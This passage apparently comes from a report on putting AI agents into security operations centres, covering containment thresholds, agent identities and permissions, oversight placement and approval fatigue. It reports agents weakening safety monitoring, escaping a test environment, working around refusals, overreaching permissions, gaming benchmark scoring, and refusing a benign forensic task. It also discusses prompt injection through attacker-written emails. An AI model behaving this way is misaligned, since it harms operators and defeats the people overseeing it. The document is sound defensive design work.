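A benchmark's scoring also implies a threshold. Barnes gives 1 point for a correct containment, deducts 0.5 for a wrongful one and deducts nothing for a missed one. The paper justifies the deduction by comparison with junior analysts, who learn that isolating the wrong server takes production down. But apart from a small deduction for each step, the scoring favours acting whenever p exceeds 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one in three. That threshold might suit laptops, but it is far too low for the production server. Deductions for wrongful containment are also capped at 1 point for each type of action, so a third wrongful isolation loses no more points.

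Barnes acknowledges that a model can score well by trying every available action and warns against using the total score to decide whether an agent is ready for use. In a preliminary experiment, a small model trained with this scoring acted in 75 per cent of episodes and took a wrongful action in 70 per cent.

*SIR-Bench* weights errors the other way. It penalises missed attacks much more than false alarms, because a false alarm wastes an analyst's time but does no direct security harm. That is reasonable for an agent that only sorts alerts. Once the same agent can isolate a server, its false alarms cause outages, and a high score is little help in deciding whether it should have that power.

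### Human review against automatic containment

Canale compared the two approaches by feeding a triage model's verdicts on 73 simulated attacks into a response simulator. Under the first policy, a person reviewed every alert after a delay drawn from a model of working hours. Under the second, the tool isolated the target at once if the verdict was "malicious" with a confidence of at least 0.8, closed the alert if the verdict was "benign", and passed the rest to a person. A stricter version raised the isolation threshold to 0.95.

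| | Human review | Automatic containment |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Human reviews a day | 76 | 6 |

Automatic containment was three times as fast and needed a twelfth as many reviews, but it contained about half as many attacks. Much of that loss probably comes from the alerts the model closed, not from the containment itself. A centre could let a tool isolate machines on a confident "malicious" verdict and send all other alerts to analysts, but Canale did not test this combination. The two policies also contained different sets of attacks, which may explain part of the difference in their median times.

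The tool took 16 actions a day, and two of them hit harmless activity, such as an engineer working on an outage. That makes 87.5 per cent of its actions correct, above the 20 per cent threshold for laptops but below the 93 per cent threshold for servers. The stricter version took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful, so it avoided 0.7 wrongful actions but gave up about 1.3 correct ones. At the costs used above, the stricter version is worse for laptops, because it saves $7,000 a day but adds $52,000 of damage. For production servers it saves $350,000 a day and adds the same damage, so a single confidence limit can't suit both.

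These proportions depend on how common attacks are. Suppose a real company had a hundredth as many attacks as Canale's simulated one but the same amount of harmless activity. The tool would still isolate two harmless targets a day but only one real one a week. About 93 per cent of its actions would then be wrongful, and the chance that a given action was justified, about 0.07, would be too low even for laptops. Canale concludes that automatic action suits only a narrow set of cases, where confidence is high and a mistake would affect little.

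### Cleaning up before release

Containment gives defenders time, but someone still has to remove the intruder before reconnecting the machine. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested 23 models on the work that follows containment. Each model received a copy of the disk from a compromised cloud computer, along with alerts and scan results from a security product. It had to work out what the attacker had done and write a plan to repair the damage. The test used ten such computers, on which the researchers had carried out real attacks. Three language models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints, and on a sample of 60 their scores closely matched those of a human expert.

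All 23 models were better at finding problems than at planning how to fix them. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0 per cent for detection and 65.7 per cent for its plans, while GPT-5.5 scored 70.7 and 36.0 per cent. No model found and fixed everything on any of the ten computers. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to incomplete plans rather than wrong actions. A typical plan stopped the malicious program and deleted its file, but didn't replace the stolen passwords or block the attacker's outgoing connection.

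Models were also weak at finding persistence mechanisms, the hidden settings that let an attacker's program start again after a reboot or clean-up. If a tool releases a computer from isolation after a repair plan that missed one, the attack may resume on a machine the centre believes is clean. The plans rarely included a check that normal services still worked, so a repair can cause a new outage after the isolation has ended.

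Opus 4.7 failed differently on one of the ten computers, which a worm had infected. It refused the task on every attempt, on safety grounds, and produced no report, so its averages cover only the other nine. A centre that relies on a single model could meet the same refusal during an incident, and would need a person or another model ready to take over.

Written procedures helped considerably when Wang and colleagues gave some models the general routines of a working incident-response team, without any test answers. GPT-5.4's planning score on one computer rose from 26 to 83 per cent. But GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on another, probably because the model stopped looking once it reached the end of the checklist. The benchmark grades plans, not live actions, so it doesn't measure how often an agent would break a working service while carrying out its plan.

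### Making mistakes cheaper to undo

A centre can lower C instead of trying to make every judgement right. The simplest way is to reconnect an isolated machine automatically unless someone confirms the isolation within 30 minutes, so that a false alarm at two in the morning doesn't keep the machine offline until the office opens. A real intruder could regain access to the machine while the analyst is busy, so automatic release suits weak evidence on ordinary laptops better than strong evidence on a server that controls logins.

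Before changing anything, the tool should also record the current state, including which groups an account belongs to and which firewall rules are in force. Otherwise an analyst who wants to reverse the action has to recall these details. Some actions cannot be reversed. Switching a computer off erases its memory, which investigators may need, while isolating it from the network leaves the memory intact. Wiping a disk is permanent unless a good backup exists. The centre can find out how long a release takes only by practising it, preferably with several machines at once and without the accounts that an attack might have disabled.

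A narrower action can be better than either full containment or waiting. In the earlier production server example, with p at 0.7 and D at $40,000, waiting costs $28,000 on average and isolating the server costs $150,000. Suppose the tool could instead block only the server's outgoing connections to unfamiliar addresses, which would cost $20,000 if wrong and prevent half the damage if right. The expected cost would be 0.3 × $20,000 + 0.7 × $20,000 = $20,000, less than either alternative. The tool can apply that block immediately and leave the decision about full isolation to an analyst.

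An agent might also compare the options before it acts. Gao and colleagues report that language-model agents often propose response actions that look plausible but don't fit the situation. They trained a fairly small model to suggest several actions, predict the recovery that would follow each one and choose the one with the shortest expected recovery. If the alerts that follow differ from its prediction, the model updates its estimate of the attack and plans again. On published incident logs, its recovery times were up to 23 per cent shorter than those of leading general-purpose models.

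However, this method counts only the minutes that recovery takes. It treats isolating a server as a few seconds' work whether the server holds test data or processes every customer's payments, unless the outage prolongs the recovery itself. An agent that plans this way still needs someone who knows what the server does to supply the business cost of each action.

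## Accounts, permissions and logs

A model can isolate a server or delete an email only through an account that has permission to do so. The account also determines whose name appears in the log and what the centre can switch off if the tool goes wrong. A copilot may work through the analyst's account, but an agent that runs overnight, when no analyst is logged in, needs its own account.

### One request, two accounts

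Suppose a payroll clerk reports a phishing email, a message that imitates a trusted sender to steal passwords. The centre's analysts want to find and quarantine every copy before anyone else opens one.

With a copilot, an analyst asks for a list of copies of an email, reviews it and clicks a button to quarantine them. The copilot sends the mail system the analyst's access token, a piece of data showing that the analyst has logged in, so the mail system applies the analyst's permissions. If the analyst can also read any mailbox and permanently delete messages, the copilot can too, although this task requires neither.

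If a copilot uses an analyst's account to search 4,000 mailboxes and move 212 messages, the log attributes both actions to the analyst. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion article, points out that an entry under an employee's name doesn't show whether the employee or the software acted, or whether the software did the job in an unexpected way. If the copilot moves the wrong messages, the centre can disable the analyst's account, but that also locks the analyst out in the middle of an incident.

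An agent with its own account can start from the clerk's report. The mail system applies the agent's permissions, which might let the agent search by sender and subject and quarantine up to 500 messages an hour, but not read other mail or delete anything. The log names the agent, the ticket and the rule that launched it. If the agent goes wrong, the centre can revoke its access while the analysts keep working. NHIMG's *AI agent identity abuse exposes the limits of least privilege* also gives this advantage as a reason for separate identities.

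But a separate account can also give people powers they shouldn't have. A trainee who isn't allowed to quarantine mail could ask the agent to do it, and the request would reach the mail system under the agent's account, which has permission. Delegated access solves this by having the agent act for a named person under its own identity, with a token that identifies both. In *Back to the Future* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends building on existing delegation standards such as OAuth 2.0, which many websites use to give one application limited access to another.

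| | Analyst's own login | Tool's own account | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions that apply | The analyst's | The tool's | Only those that both have |
| Name in the log | The analyst | The tool | Both |
| What the centre can revoke | The analyst's session or account | The tool's access | The tool's access for that analyst |

The last column describes a well-designed system. A centre that simply turns on OAuth can still grant a tool far more than it needs.

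### The confused deputy

The trainee's request is a simple case of a confused deputy, a trusted tool that someone gets to misuse its permissions. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in four other countries, describes a more serious case. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments. The company takes longer to notice the attack because the actions come from a trusted agent and look legitimate in the logs.

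A SOC is unusually exposed to this problem because its tools have to read text that attackers wrote. Phishing emails, file names and web addresses are evidence, so the centre can't simply filter them out. Prompt injections in that text may steer a tool that has powers the attacker lacks, as realistic fakes sometimes did in Barnes's tests.

An outsider with no account at the company could get an alert closed or a defender's account disabled. Even a read-only tool may reveal what the defenders know if it can send queries to outside websites.

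Delegated access prevents a trainee from using an agent to exceed the trainee's own permissions, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from exploiting permissions that the analyst and agent both have. If both can quarantine mail, a request that originated in a malicious email passes the same checks as a genuine one. Giving the agent a separate identity helps the centre trace the action and shut off the agent afterwards, but it doesn't show whether the agent had a good reason to act.

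### NIST's ten tenets applied to a response agent

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published on 27 October, contains ten principles for managing agents' identities and access. It follows a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which drew more than 600 responses. The tenets are not specific to SOCs, but in the talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), Galluzzo, who co-wrote them, includes cybersecurity operations among the tasks organisations now give agents.

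Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST wants each agent to have its own identity, which the organisation can trace to whoever launched it. The agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The system should keep an agent's permissions separate from its decisions about what to try, and record its actions where the agent can't alter them. NIST considers guardrails, by which it mainly means safeguards built into the model, insufficient on their own.

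Giving the phishing agent a separate identity starts with recording its owner, purpose and permitted systems in a register. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also proposes giving each agent a short-lived identity linked to evidence such as a digital signature of its current code and model, and checking both the identity and the evidence at every critical operation. If someone replaced the model, the signature would no longer match and the mail system could refuse the request. This matters for accuracy as well as security, because a centre that has measured one model's error rate knows little about its replacement's.

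Minimal access means the phishing agent can search for this message and quarantine copies of it. Temporary access means its token expires soon after the job is done, perhaps after 15 minutes. NIST warns that many keys and tokens don't prove who is using them, so anyone who obtains a copy can use it. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky, who works for the security vendor Netskope, writes that in August 2025 attackers stole tokens belonging to Drift, an AI sales chat agent, and used them to take data from more than 700 organisations. Kovalsky blames broad access that organisations rarely reviewed.

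A short lifetime limits how long an intruder can use a stolen token, but some intruders need less than a minute. The mail system can also require the agent to prove with each request that it holds a secret key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised separate guidelines on protecting tokens. They cover issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, as Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*.

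To keep permissions outside the model, the centre puts an ordinary program between the agent and the mail system. The process has four steps:

1. The model proposes an action, such as quarantining 212 messages from one sender.
2. The program checks the agent's identity, the ticket, the type of action, the targets and the number of messages against written rules.
3. It allows the action, refuses it or sends it to an analyst.
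4. If the answer is yes, the program issues a token for that action alone.

The program that checks the agent's requests always gives the same result for the same request under the same conditions, however persuasive the email was. If the model proposes disabling the finance director's account, the program blocks the request because this agent may only quarantine mail. The program must check permissions at every request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a system which checks them only at startup may keep acting on an approval that no longer applies. The agent must also be unable to edit the rules.

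These rules don't assess whether a permitted action is sensible, so an attacker might still trick the agent into quarantining a supplier's genuine invoices, up to the hourly limit. Biometric Update reports that preventing this kind of misuse, known as the confused deputy problem, takes a combination of delegation, minimal access, separate policy and predictable access decisions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet fully satisfy every tenet, and plans a practice guide with working examples. According to the project's page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST still invites comments on a rolling basis, so there is no finished test to support a supplier's claim that its agents are "NIST-compliant".

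### Logs and stop controls the agent can't reach

In another scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an agent that installs software updates deletes firewall logs because someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to and its permissions allow it. The remedy is to give agents no write access to logs and to hold every request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.

The phishing agent's log should come from the program that checks its requests and from the mail system that carries them out. A co-founder of the security company Mitiga argues in the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that a centre should treat an agent's account of its own actions as a claim rather than evidence. If the agent reports quarantining 212 messages but the mail system recorded 260, the centre should investigate the other 48.

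Tamper-evident logs make later changes visible. One common method gives each entry a code calculated from that entry and the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the entries that follow. This doesn't stop someone from deleting the whole log, so a copy should be on a separate system, under accounts that neither the agent nor its operators control.

ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. This is a strong reason to keep logs and stop controls out of an agent's reach.

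Preventing an agent from interfering with its own oversight is harder in a SOC than in most departments, because a response agent's job is to disable accounts and isolate servers. It could isolate the server that stores its logs or disable the account of the administrator who can stop it. The rules should exclude both from the agent's possible targets, along with the program that checks its permissions. An agent that tunes detection rules should not be able to change or disable the rules that detect activity by its own account.

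A stop control should end the agent's program and revoke its access, because, as the Mitiga co-founder points out, tokens may remain valid after the program stops. The centre also has to look for anything the agent left behind, such as a newly authorised application. Analysts can practise these steps during a quiet shift and time how long the last token takes to stop working.

### Separating reading from acting

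An attacker could use a hostile email to act on accounts if the agent that reads it also has power over them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends separate roles with clear boundaries, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator", which takes actions.

In the phishing case, the reader opens the email, searches the logs and looks up the sender, but has no permission to change anything. It then fills in a form with fixed fields for the message's identifier, a verdict from a short list, the proposed action and links to the evidence. The actuator receives the form but never the email. It can be a simple program with no language model for an attacker to manipulate. Before the actuator acts, the permission rules confirm that the message exists and that each listed mailbox received it.

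The form must not include a free-text field that a second model reads, because an attacker's words could then pass from one model to the next. Even with a strict form, a misled reader can still mark a phishing email as harmless, and the actuator, working as designed, will do nothing. The split therefore protects much better against unwanted actions than against missed attacks.

Project Navi, a company that responded to NIST's concept paper, proposes a similar design for software-development agents. It keeps an untrusted agent, a hardened broker and a privileged runner in separate containers, which are isolated environments for running software. The proposal shows how a centre might arrange these parts, but it isn't evidence of how many attacks that would stop.

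The separation also reduces flexibility somewhat. If an attack requires a response that isn't on the form, the actuator can't carry it out, so the case goes to an analyst. This is often acceptable for a response agent, because unusual actions on live systems are the ones the centre has tested least.

### What a copilot also needs

NIST's concept paper is about agents that automate tasks across systems and data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls*. A copilot that only answers questions about pasted text has no access to revoke, but one that can search mailboxes or logs needs several of the same protections as an agent.

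| Measure | Response agent | Copilot that searches systems | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own identity in the log | Yes | Yes, with the analyst's | Registering and retiring identities |
| Narrow, short-lived access | Yes | Yes, read-only | Adjusting permissions when work changes |
| Permission check on each request | Yes | Yes | A short delay, and a service that can fail |
| Separate reader and actuator | Yes | The analyst acts, outside the copilot's session | An extra step for the analyst |
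| Log it can't alter | Yes | Yes | Storage and review |
| Limit on actions per hour | Yes | No, but a limit on data retrieved | Someone must be available to raise it |

A read-only delegated token enforces the separation between a copilot, which reads and advises, and the analyst, who acts. If the copilot works through the analyst's full login instead, the same session that reads a hostile email also has permission to disable accounts, and only the product's design prevents the copilot from doing so. The university tool that Banstola and colleagues built achieves much the same separation with a fixed set of read-only functions.

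Copilots that run on an analyst's computer need particular care. NIST warns that a local agent with the user's credentials can impersonate that user and act with all their access. It recommends confining such tools to a hardened environment or a sandbox, a restricted space where they can run commands without reaching the rest of the machine. It also notes that tools that can ask users questions may ask for passwords. Analysts should never need to type a password into a copilot's chat window.

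### The cost in speed and upkeep

Permission checks usually add little delay. If each takes 50 milliseconds and an investigation makes 20 requests, they add one second to work that takes an analyst many minutes. It is harder to decide what should happen when the checking service fails. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control vendor Permit.io, describes the choice between halting critical work and letting requests through unchecked. A SOC could halt the agent's actions and have analysts take over through emergency accounts, provided it has enough analysts on shift. If it has too few, an attacker who can knock out the service can choose when the agent's work stops.

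Keeping the register up to date takes more effort. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* reports a survey of 400 security leaders by its sister company Omdia. They were typically involved in 22 agent projects each, or 16 at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees, and each project can contain many agents. The Cloud Security Alliance observes that nobody "offboards" an agent as they would a departing employee, so an agent may keep its access after it is no longer needed. The Alliance also considers quarterly access reviews too slow when the number of identities grows daily.

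Automatic expiry reduces this work. Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* (2026) recommends that temporary agents expire automatically and that owners regularly justify the access of long-lived ones. To find excessive permissions, NHIMG suggests removing some in a sandbox and checking whether the agent can still do its job. For a SOC agent, the test should cover rare emergencies as well as a normal week, or the centre may remove a permission that the agent needs only during a major attack.

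Logs are the other continuing expense. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents' logs can be large, repetitive and hard to interpret, and SOCs already collect more data than they can use. A centre could keep the identity, ticket, action, target and permission decision for a long time and delete the model's lengthy working notes sooner. Ninety days may be too short for the essential records. The Mitiga co-founder notes that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May 2026. By then, a company with a typical 90-day limit could have lost the evidence.

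## Where human oversight should sit

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but a security operations centre also has to decide when people should oversee the agent's work. People can write rules in advance, approve an action before it happens, supervise the agent while it works, or review and reverse the action afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends human control points throughout an agent's work and says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

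Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. someone logs in to an administrator's account at a freight company from an unfamiliar laptop and starts copying the company's full user list. The administrator may be setting up a new machine during overnight maintenance, or an intruder may have stolen the password. An agent reads the logs and proposes disabling the account.

### Rules written in advance

The people who write the rules can take weeks over them, but they don't know the details of the incident the agent will face. They can forbid the agent to disable the last working administrator account, cap the number of accounts it disables in an hour, or let it isolate ordinary laptops freely. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026), which combines fixed rules with a local language model, notes that engineers can easily inspect such rules and test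 them at their limits. Rules prevent whole categories of mistake and work equally well at any hour.

Permission rules can't stop a permitted action against the wrong target. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites Michael and Roesner's analysis of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. For example, a rule that lets the agent disable any administrator who logs in from a new device may be sensible for most of the year, but it would let the agent lock out all the administrators in the week when the company replaces their laptops.

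Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. The study also notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal. If a rule blocks only the command that disables an account, the agent might reset the password instead, which also locks the owner out. The rule therefore has to cover every action that would lock the owner out.

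### Approval before the action

If the freight company's rules require approval, the on-call analyst gets a request on their phone. They need to answer before the intruder does serious damage, but they don't know how long that will take. They may know about the maintenance, or can ring the administrator, so they can catch an action that is badly timed or aimed at the wrong target. They can't catch an attack if the agent never proposed an action against it.

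How much human reviewers catch depends on what the approval request shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave them too little information, usually because it showed a command but not its effect. A request that reads "disable account adm-07" has the same fault. The analyst needs to know that the account belongs to one of two administrators on duty, who has a maintenance booking until four and whom nobody has phoned yet.

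An approval request may leave out information the analyst needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes this point about agents in general. For example, an analyst might reasonably approve isolating the backup server, and an hour later a colleague might reasonably approve disabling the only administrator who can restore it. Neither request would show that the company was about to lose its means of recovery. Each request should therefore list the agent's other recent actions on connected systems.

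An approval step can also fail for technical reasons. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building a queue to hold an agent's actions for human approval. An audit later found ways around it, including scripts that carried on when a required component was missing. A centre can test for this by rejecting a request, then by switching off the approval service, and checking each time that the agent does nothing. An analyst may also approve a block that the firewall then fails to apply, so *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* recommends recording the decision and the technical result separately. Otherwise the analyst may wrongly believe the intruder is shut out.

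### Supervision and later review

A supervisor watches a live list of the agent's steps and can interrupt. Disabling an account takes about a second, which is too fast for anyone to stop, so the supervisor can only reverse it quickly. A search across 300 machines or a twenty-minute server repair leaves time to step in. Supervisors are also well placed to notice a pattern that no single request would show, such as a fourth administrator losing access in ten minutes. They will struggle to notice what the agent has overlooked, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

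Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that the AI company Anthropic studied millions of interactions, including many with its coding agent. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted more often when something looked unusual. This suggests that as people learn a tool, they move from approving each step to supervising, but it doesn't show that they catch more errors that way.

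A centre can give analysts time to object by having the agent wait, say, three minutes before it disables an account. The agent will go ahead if nobody responds, even if that is because the on-call analyst is asleep, so the delay suits only actions that the centre would be willing to let the agent take alone.

Reviewers have the most information, because by morning they have the complete logs and the administrator's complaint, and they may have days to study them. They can identify wrongful lockouts and repeated misjudgements, and by sampling closed alerts they can find some of the attacks the agent missed. But if an intruder has already copied the user list, reviewers can't get it back. Aaron Bugal, a field chief information security officer at the security company Sophos, told PCQuest that reviewing autonomous decisions matters most in the first 90 to 180 days. He gave no measurements to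 support that range, and a centre with few serious incidents might learn little in six months.

### How long an analyst has for each request

Two analysts on an eight-hour shift have 960 minutes between them. If their agents send 300 requests for approval, the analysts have 3.2 minutes for each. If the centre approves 240 reversible actions in advance, they have 16 minutes for each of the other 60 requests.

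Both figures, 3.2 and 16 minutes, assume that the analysts do nothing but handle approvals. If approvals can take only half the shift, the times fall to 1.6 and 8 minutes. Sixteen minutes is enough to open the evidence, check a maintenance calendar and make a phone call, but it is far less than the 75 minutes that Prophet Security's respondents reported for an average investigation. In 3.2 minutes, an analyst can do little more than read the agent's summary.

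Requests also arrive in bursts, so they queue. If they arrive at random and review times vary widely, a standard formula for two reviewers gives the average wait:

wait = s × u²/(1 − u²)

Here s is the average review time and u is the share of the analysts' time spent reviewing. With 300 requests at 2.9 minutes each, u is about 0.9 and a request waits around 12 minutes before anyone opens it. With 60 requests at 10 minutes each, u is 0.625 and the wait is about 6 minutes. With fewer requests, the analysts can spend more than three times as long on each one and still open it in about half the time.

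If the centre approves the 240 actions in advance and 5 per cent of them are wrong, 12 people a shift will lose access to a laptop or a login session before an analyst knows about it. The centre also has to trust that all 240 are reversible.

### Evidence of approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. The most detailed measurements of it come from programming, not from SOCs, and from a company with a product to promote. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why an automated check now replaces most requests for human approval in the company's coding agent.

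Users approved 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts, which proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans. They seem to have examined the occasional large decisions and approved the frequent small ones without much scrutiny.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers caught about 17 per cent of the commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An analyst handling half of the 300 requests would reach 50 prompts in under three hours.

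The testers had less reason to be careful than a SOC analyst, because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own systems. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17 to 5 per cent compares different people, and those who get through 50 prompts may be the ones who click fastest. The published counts imply that people caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so adding human review would raise the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. People might do better if the automated check had first removed most of the prompts, but the experiment didn't test that.

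The best SOC evidence, Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, covers verdicts rather than containment requests. It compared analysts who saw an agent's verdicts, some deliberately wrong, with analysts who worked without AI.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict | Analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless, wrongly called malicious | 54% got it wrong | 48% got it wrong |
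| Malicious, wrongly called harmless | 46% got it wrong | 17% got it wrong |
| Harmless, rightly called harmless | 14% got it wrong | 35% got it wrong |

The difference in the first row is small enough to be chance, so there is no sign that analysts approved "malicious" verdicts automatically. But when the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts missed the attack nearly three times as often as those working without AI. This is the most dangerous form of automation bias for a SOC. Part of the gap exists because analysts without AI were more suspicious of everything, as the last row shows. Each analyst also saw only one malicious email that the agent had called harmless.

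Microsoft sells the agent, and James Bono concludes from his trial that it should close emails it considers harmless without showing them to analysts, who would mostly agree with its verdict. This saves a lot of time, but automatic closure would catch none of the attacks the agent misses. Analysts who saw the agent's wrong verdict still caught 54 per cent of them, and analysts who saw no verdict caught 83 per cent, which is a strong reason to hide the verdict from the people who recheck the agent's closures.

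No published SOC data show how often analysts approve an agent's containment requests, or how many bad requests they stop. *The future of governing AI agents*, from Elastic, which sells security software that monitors agents, cites an earlier Anthropic finding that programmers approved 93 per cent of agents' requests, and argues that SOC analysts can't be expected to do better. That conclusion goes too far, because when the AI in the Microsoft trial gave a wrong "malicious" verdict, analysts who saw it judged the case about as well as those working without AI.

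Elastic's suggestions for measuring the problem are more useful. If every approval takes three seconds whatever the request, nobody is reviewing the requests. A centre can also record how often reviewers disagree with the agent, whether they open the evidence, and whether quick approvals turn out worse than slow ones. Making requests easier to reject may also help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when each correction took extra effort. Tired analysts will approve containment requests if approving takes one tap and rejecting means writing a paragraph.

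### Oversight for each action

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by impact and reversibility. A program first blocks anything on a forbidden list, then allows anything on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. A SOC also has to consider urgency, because it needs less certainty to act when waiting for a person would give an intruder time to do damage. The placements below are a starting point for a centre with someone on call at all hours.

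| Action | Impact if wrong | Reversibility | Urgency | Where oversight sits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise an incident | Low until someone relies on it | Easy to correct | Moderate | The analyst checks the linked evidence when using it |
| Close an alert | An intruder may stay for weeks | Easy to reopen, hard to notice | Low | Rules reserve some alerts for people; reviewers sample the rest |
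| Isolate a laptop | One person can't work | Minutes, if the centre has tested the release | High | Approved in advance up to an hourly limit; an analyst supervises |
| Disable an administrator | May stop repairs or lock out the defenders | Minutes, if another administrator is available | Very high | The on-call analyst approves; the agent takes smaller steps meanwhile |
| Shut down a production server | Customers lose a service | Slow, and evidence in memory is lost | Seldom higher than for isolation | The server's owner and a senior analyst decide |

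Closing an alert is the least urgent action that can do serious harm. Leaving an alert open for another hour does no damage, so attack speed is no reason to let an agent close it. The only argument for automatic closure is alert volume. Closure is also the action most likely to be overlooked in approval rules. Elastic points out that an agent closing every alert as a false positive stays within its permitted tier, so it never triggers a human check.

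Human oversight is hardest to place when the action is disabling an administrator's account, because a mistake and a delay can both do serious harm. Sophos sometimes takes reversible precautions before an investigation ends, such as preventing a user from opening new sessions. At the freight company, the agent could end the unfamiliar laptop's session and block new logins from it. The administrator could still work from her usual machine, and the analyst would have time to ring her. An intruder who has already created a second account would get around these blocks, so the analyst can't leave the case until morning.

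The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests requiring several agents to agree on moderate-risk actions, and adding human approval when the stakes are high. Agreement is weaker evidence if the agents all run on the same model or read the same misleading log. Requiring agreement could help with actions on laptops, but it shouldn't replace the phone call to the administrator.

Shutting down a server destroys evidence and rarely achieves more than isolating it. An agent can gather the facts and draft a shutdown request, but people should make the decision. They should include someone who knows what the server does, because the night analyst may not know.

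### Widening authority and withdrawing it

These placements need not be permanent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to start agents on low-risk work and give them more autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. It repeated this advice after OpenAI models, tested without their usual safeguards, escaped their test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

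Jarmak recommends expanding an agent's authority one type of action at a time. An agent that has correctly isolated a hundred laptops has not shown that it can safely disable administrator accounts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that good analysis is not evidence that an agent can safely act alone. For example, an agent may correctly identify a compromised laptop but then isolate a different one with a similar name.

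Jarmak discusses a practitioner's proposal to widen an agent's authority once people approve about 95 per cent of its suggestions without changes. The proposal includes no measurements to justify that figure. The reliability of an observed 95 per cent rate also depends heavily on the number of cases. With 19 unchanged approvals out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be between 76 and 99 per cent, while with 95 out of 100 the range is 89 to 98 per cent.

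Approvals are also a poor measure of whether the agent was right. Suppose SOC reviewers caught wrong proposals only as often as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, and approved every correct one. An agent that was wrong a quarter of the time would still have 96.6 per cent of its proposals approved and pass the 95 per cent test. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust. The record therefore has to show what happened after each action, based on an investigation by someone who didn't approve it.

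A centre should base the number of cases on the error rate it is willing to accept. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of actions are wrong, it needs 59 independently checked cases in a row without an error. For fewer than 1 per cent, it needs 299. A centre that isolates ten laptops a week could collect 59 cases in six weeks and 299 in about seven months. If it disables one administrator a month, 59 cases would take nearly five years, and the model would change many times before then. Jarmak accepts that, for some actions, a centre's own record can't justify more autonomy, however clean it is. Planted attacks can supply more cases, but only for situations the testers thought of.

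The count must include proposals that people rejected, changed or let expire. If an analyst corrects the target of every isolation before approving it, the approval rate is 100 per cent even though the agent would have isolated the wrong machine every time. Jarmak would also test whether reviewers can say which systems an action will affect and how to undo it, because those who can't are not ready to supervise the agent.

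Practitioners disagree about whether the record still holds after a change of model. Jarmak treats any new model, prompt or surrounding software as a reason to reopen it. Elastic argues that a centre can write down its investigation method separately from the model, then trust the method and give each new model only a targeted check. Canale's experiments support Jarmak's view. With the same pipeline and instructions, Gemini 4 lost none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement, while a small local model lost 15. A written method makes retesting easier, but the centre still has to test enough cases to find such a difference.

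An agent's authority should have a fixed limit that no track record can raise. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues for such a limit because whoever benefits from an agent's authority may be able to manufacture the evidence used to justify it. In a SOC, an attacker could send hundreds of easy phishing emails, let the agent earn a spotless record on them, and then exploit the wider powers it receives as a result. If the limit rules out shutting down production servers, the agent still won't be authorized to do so even if all the evidence is false.

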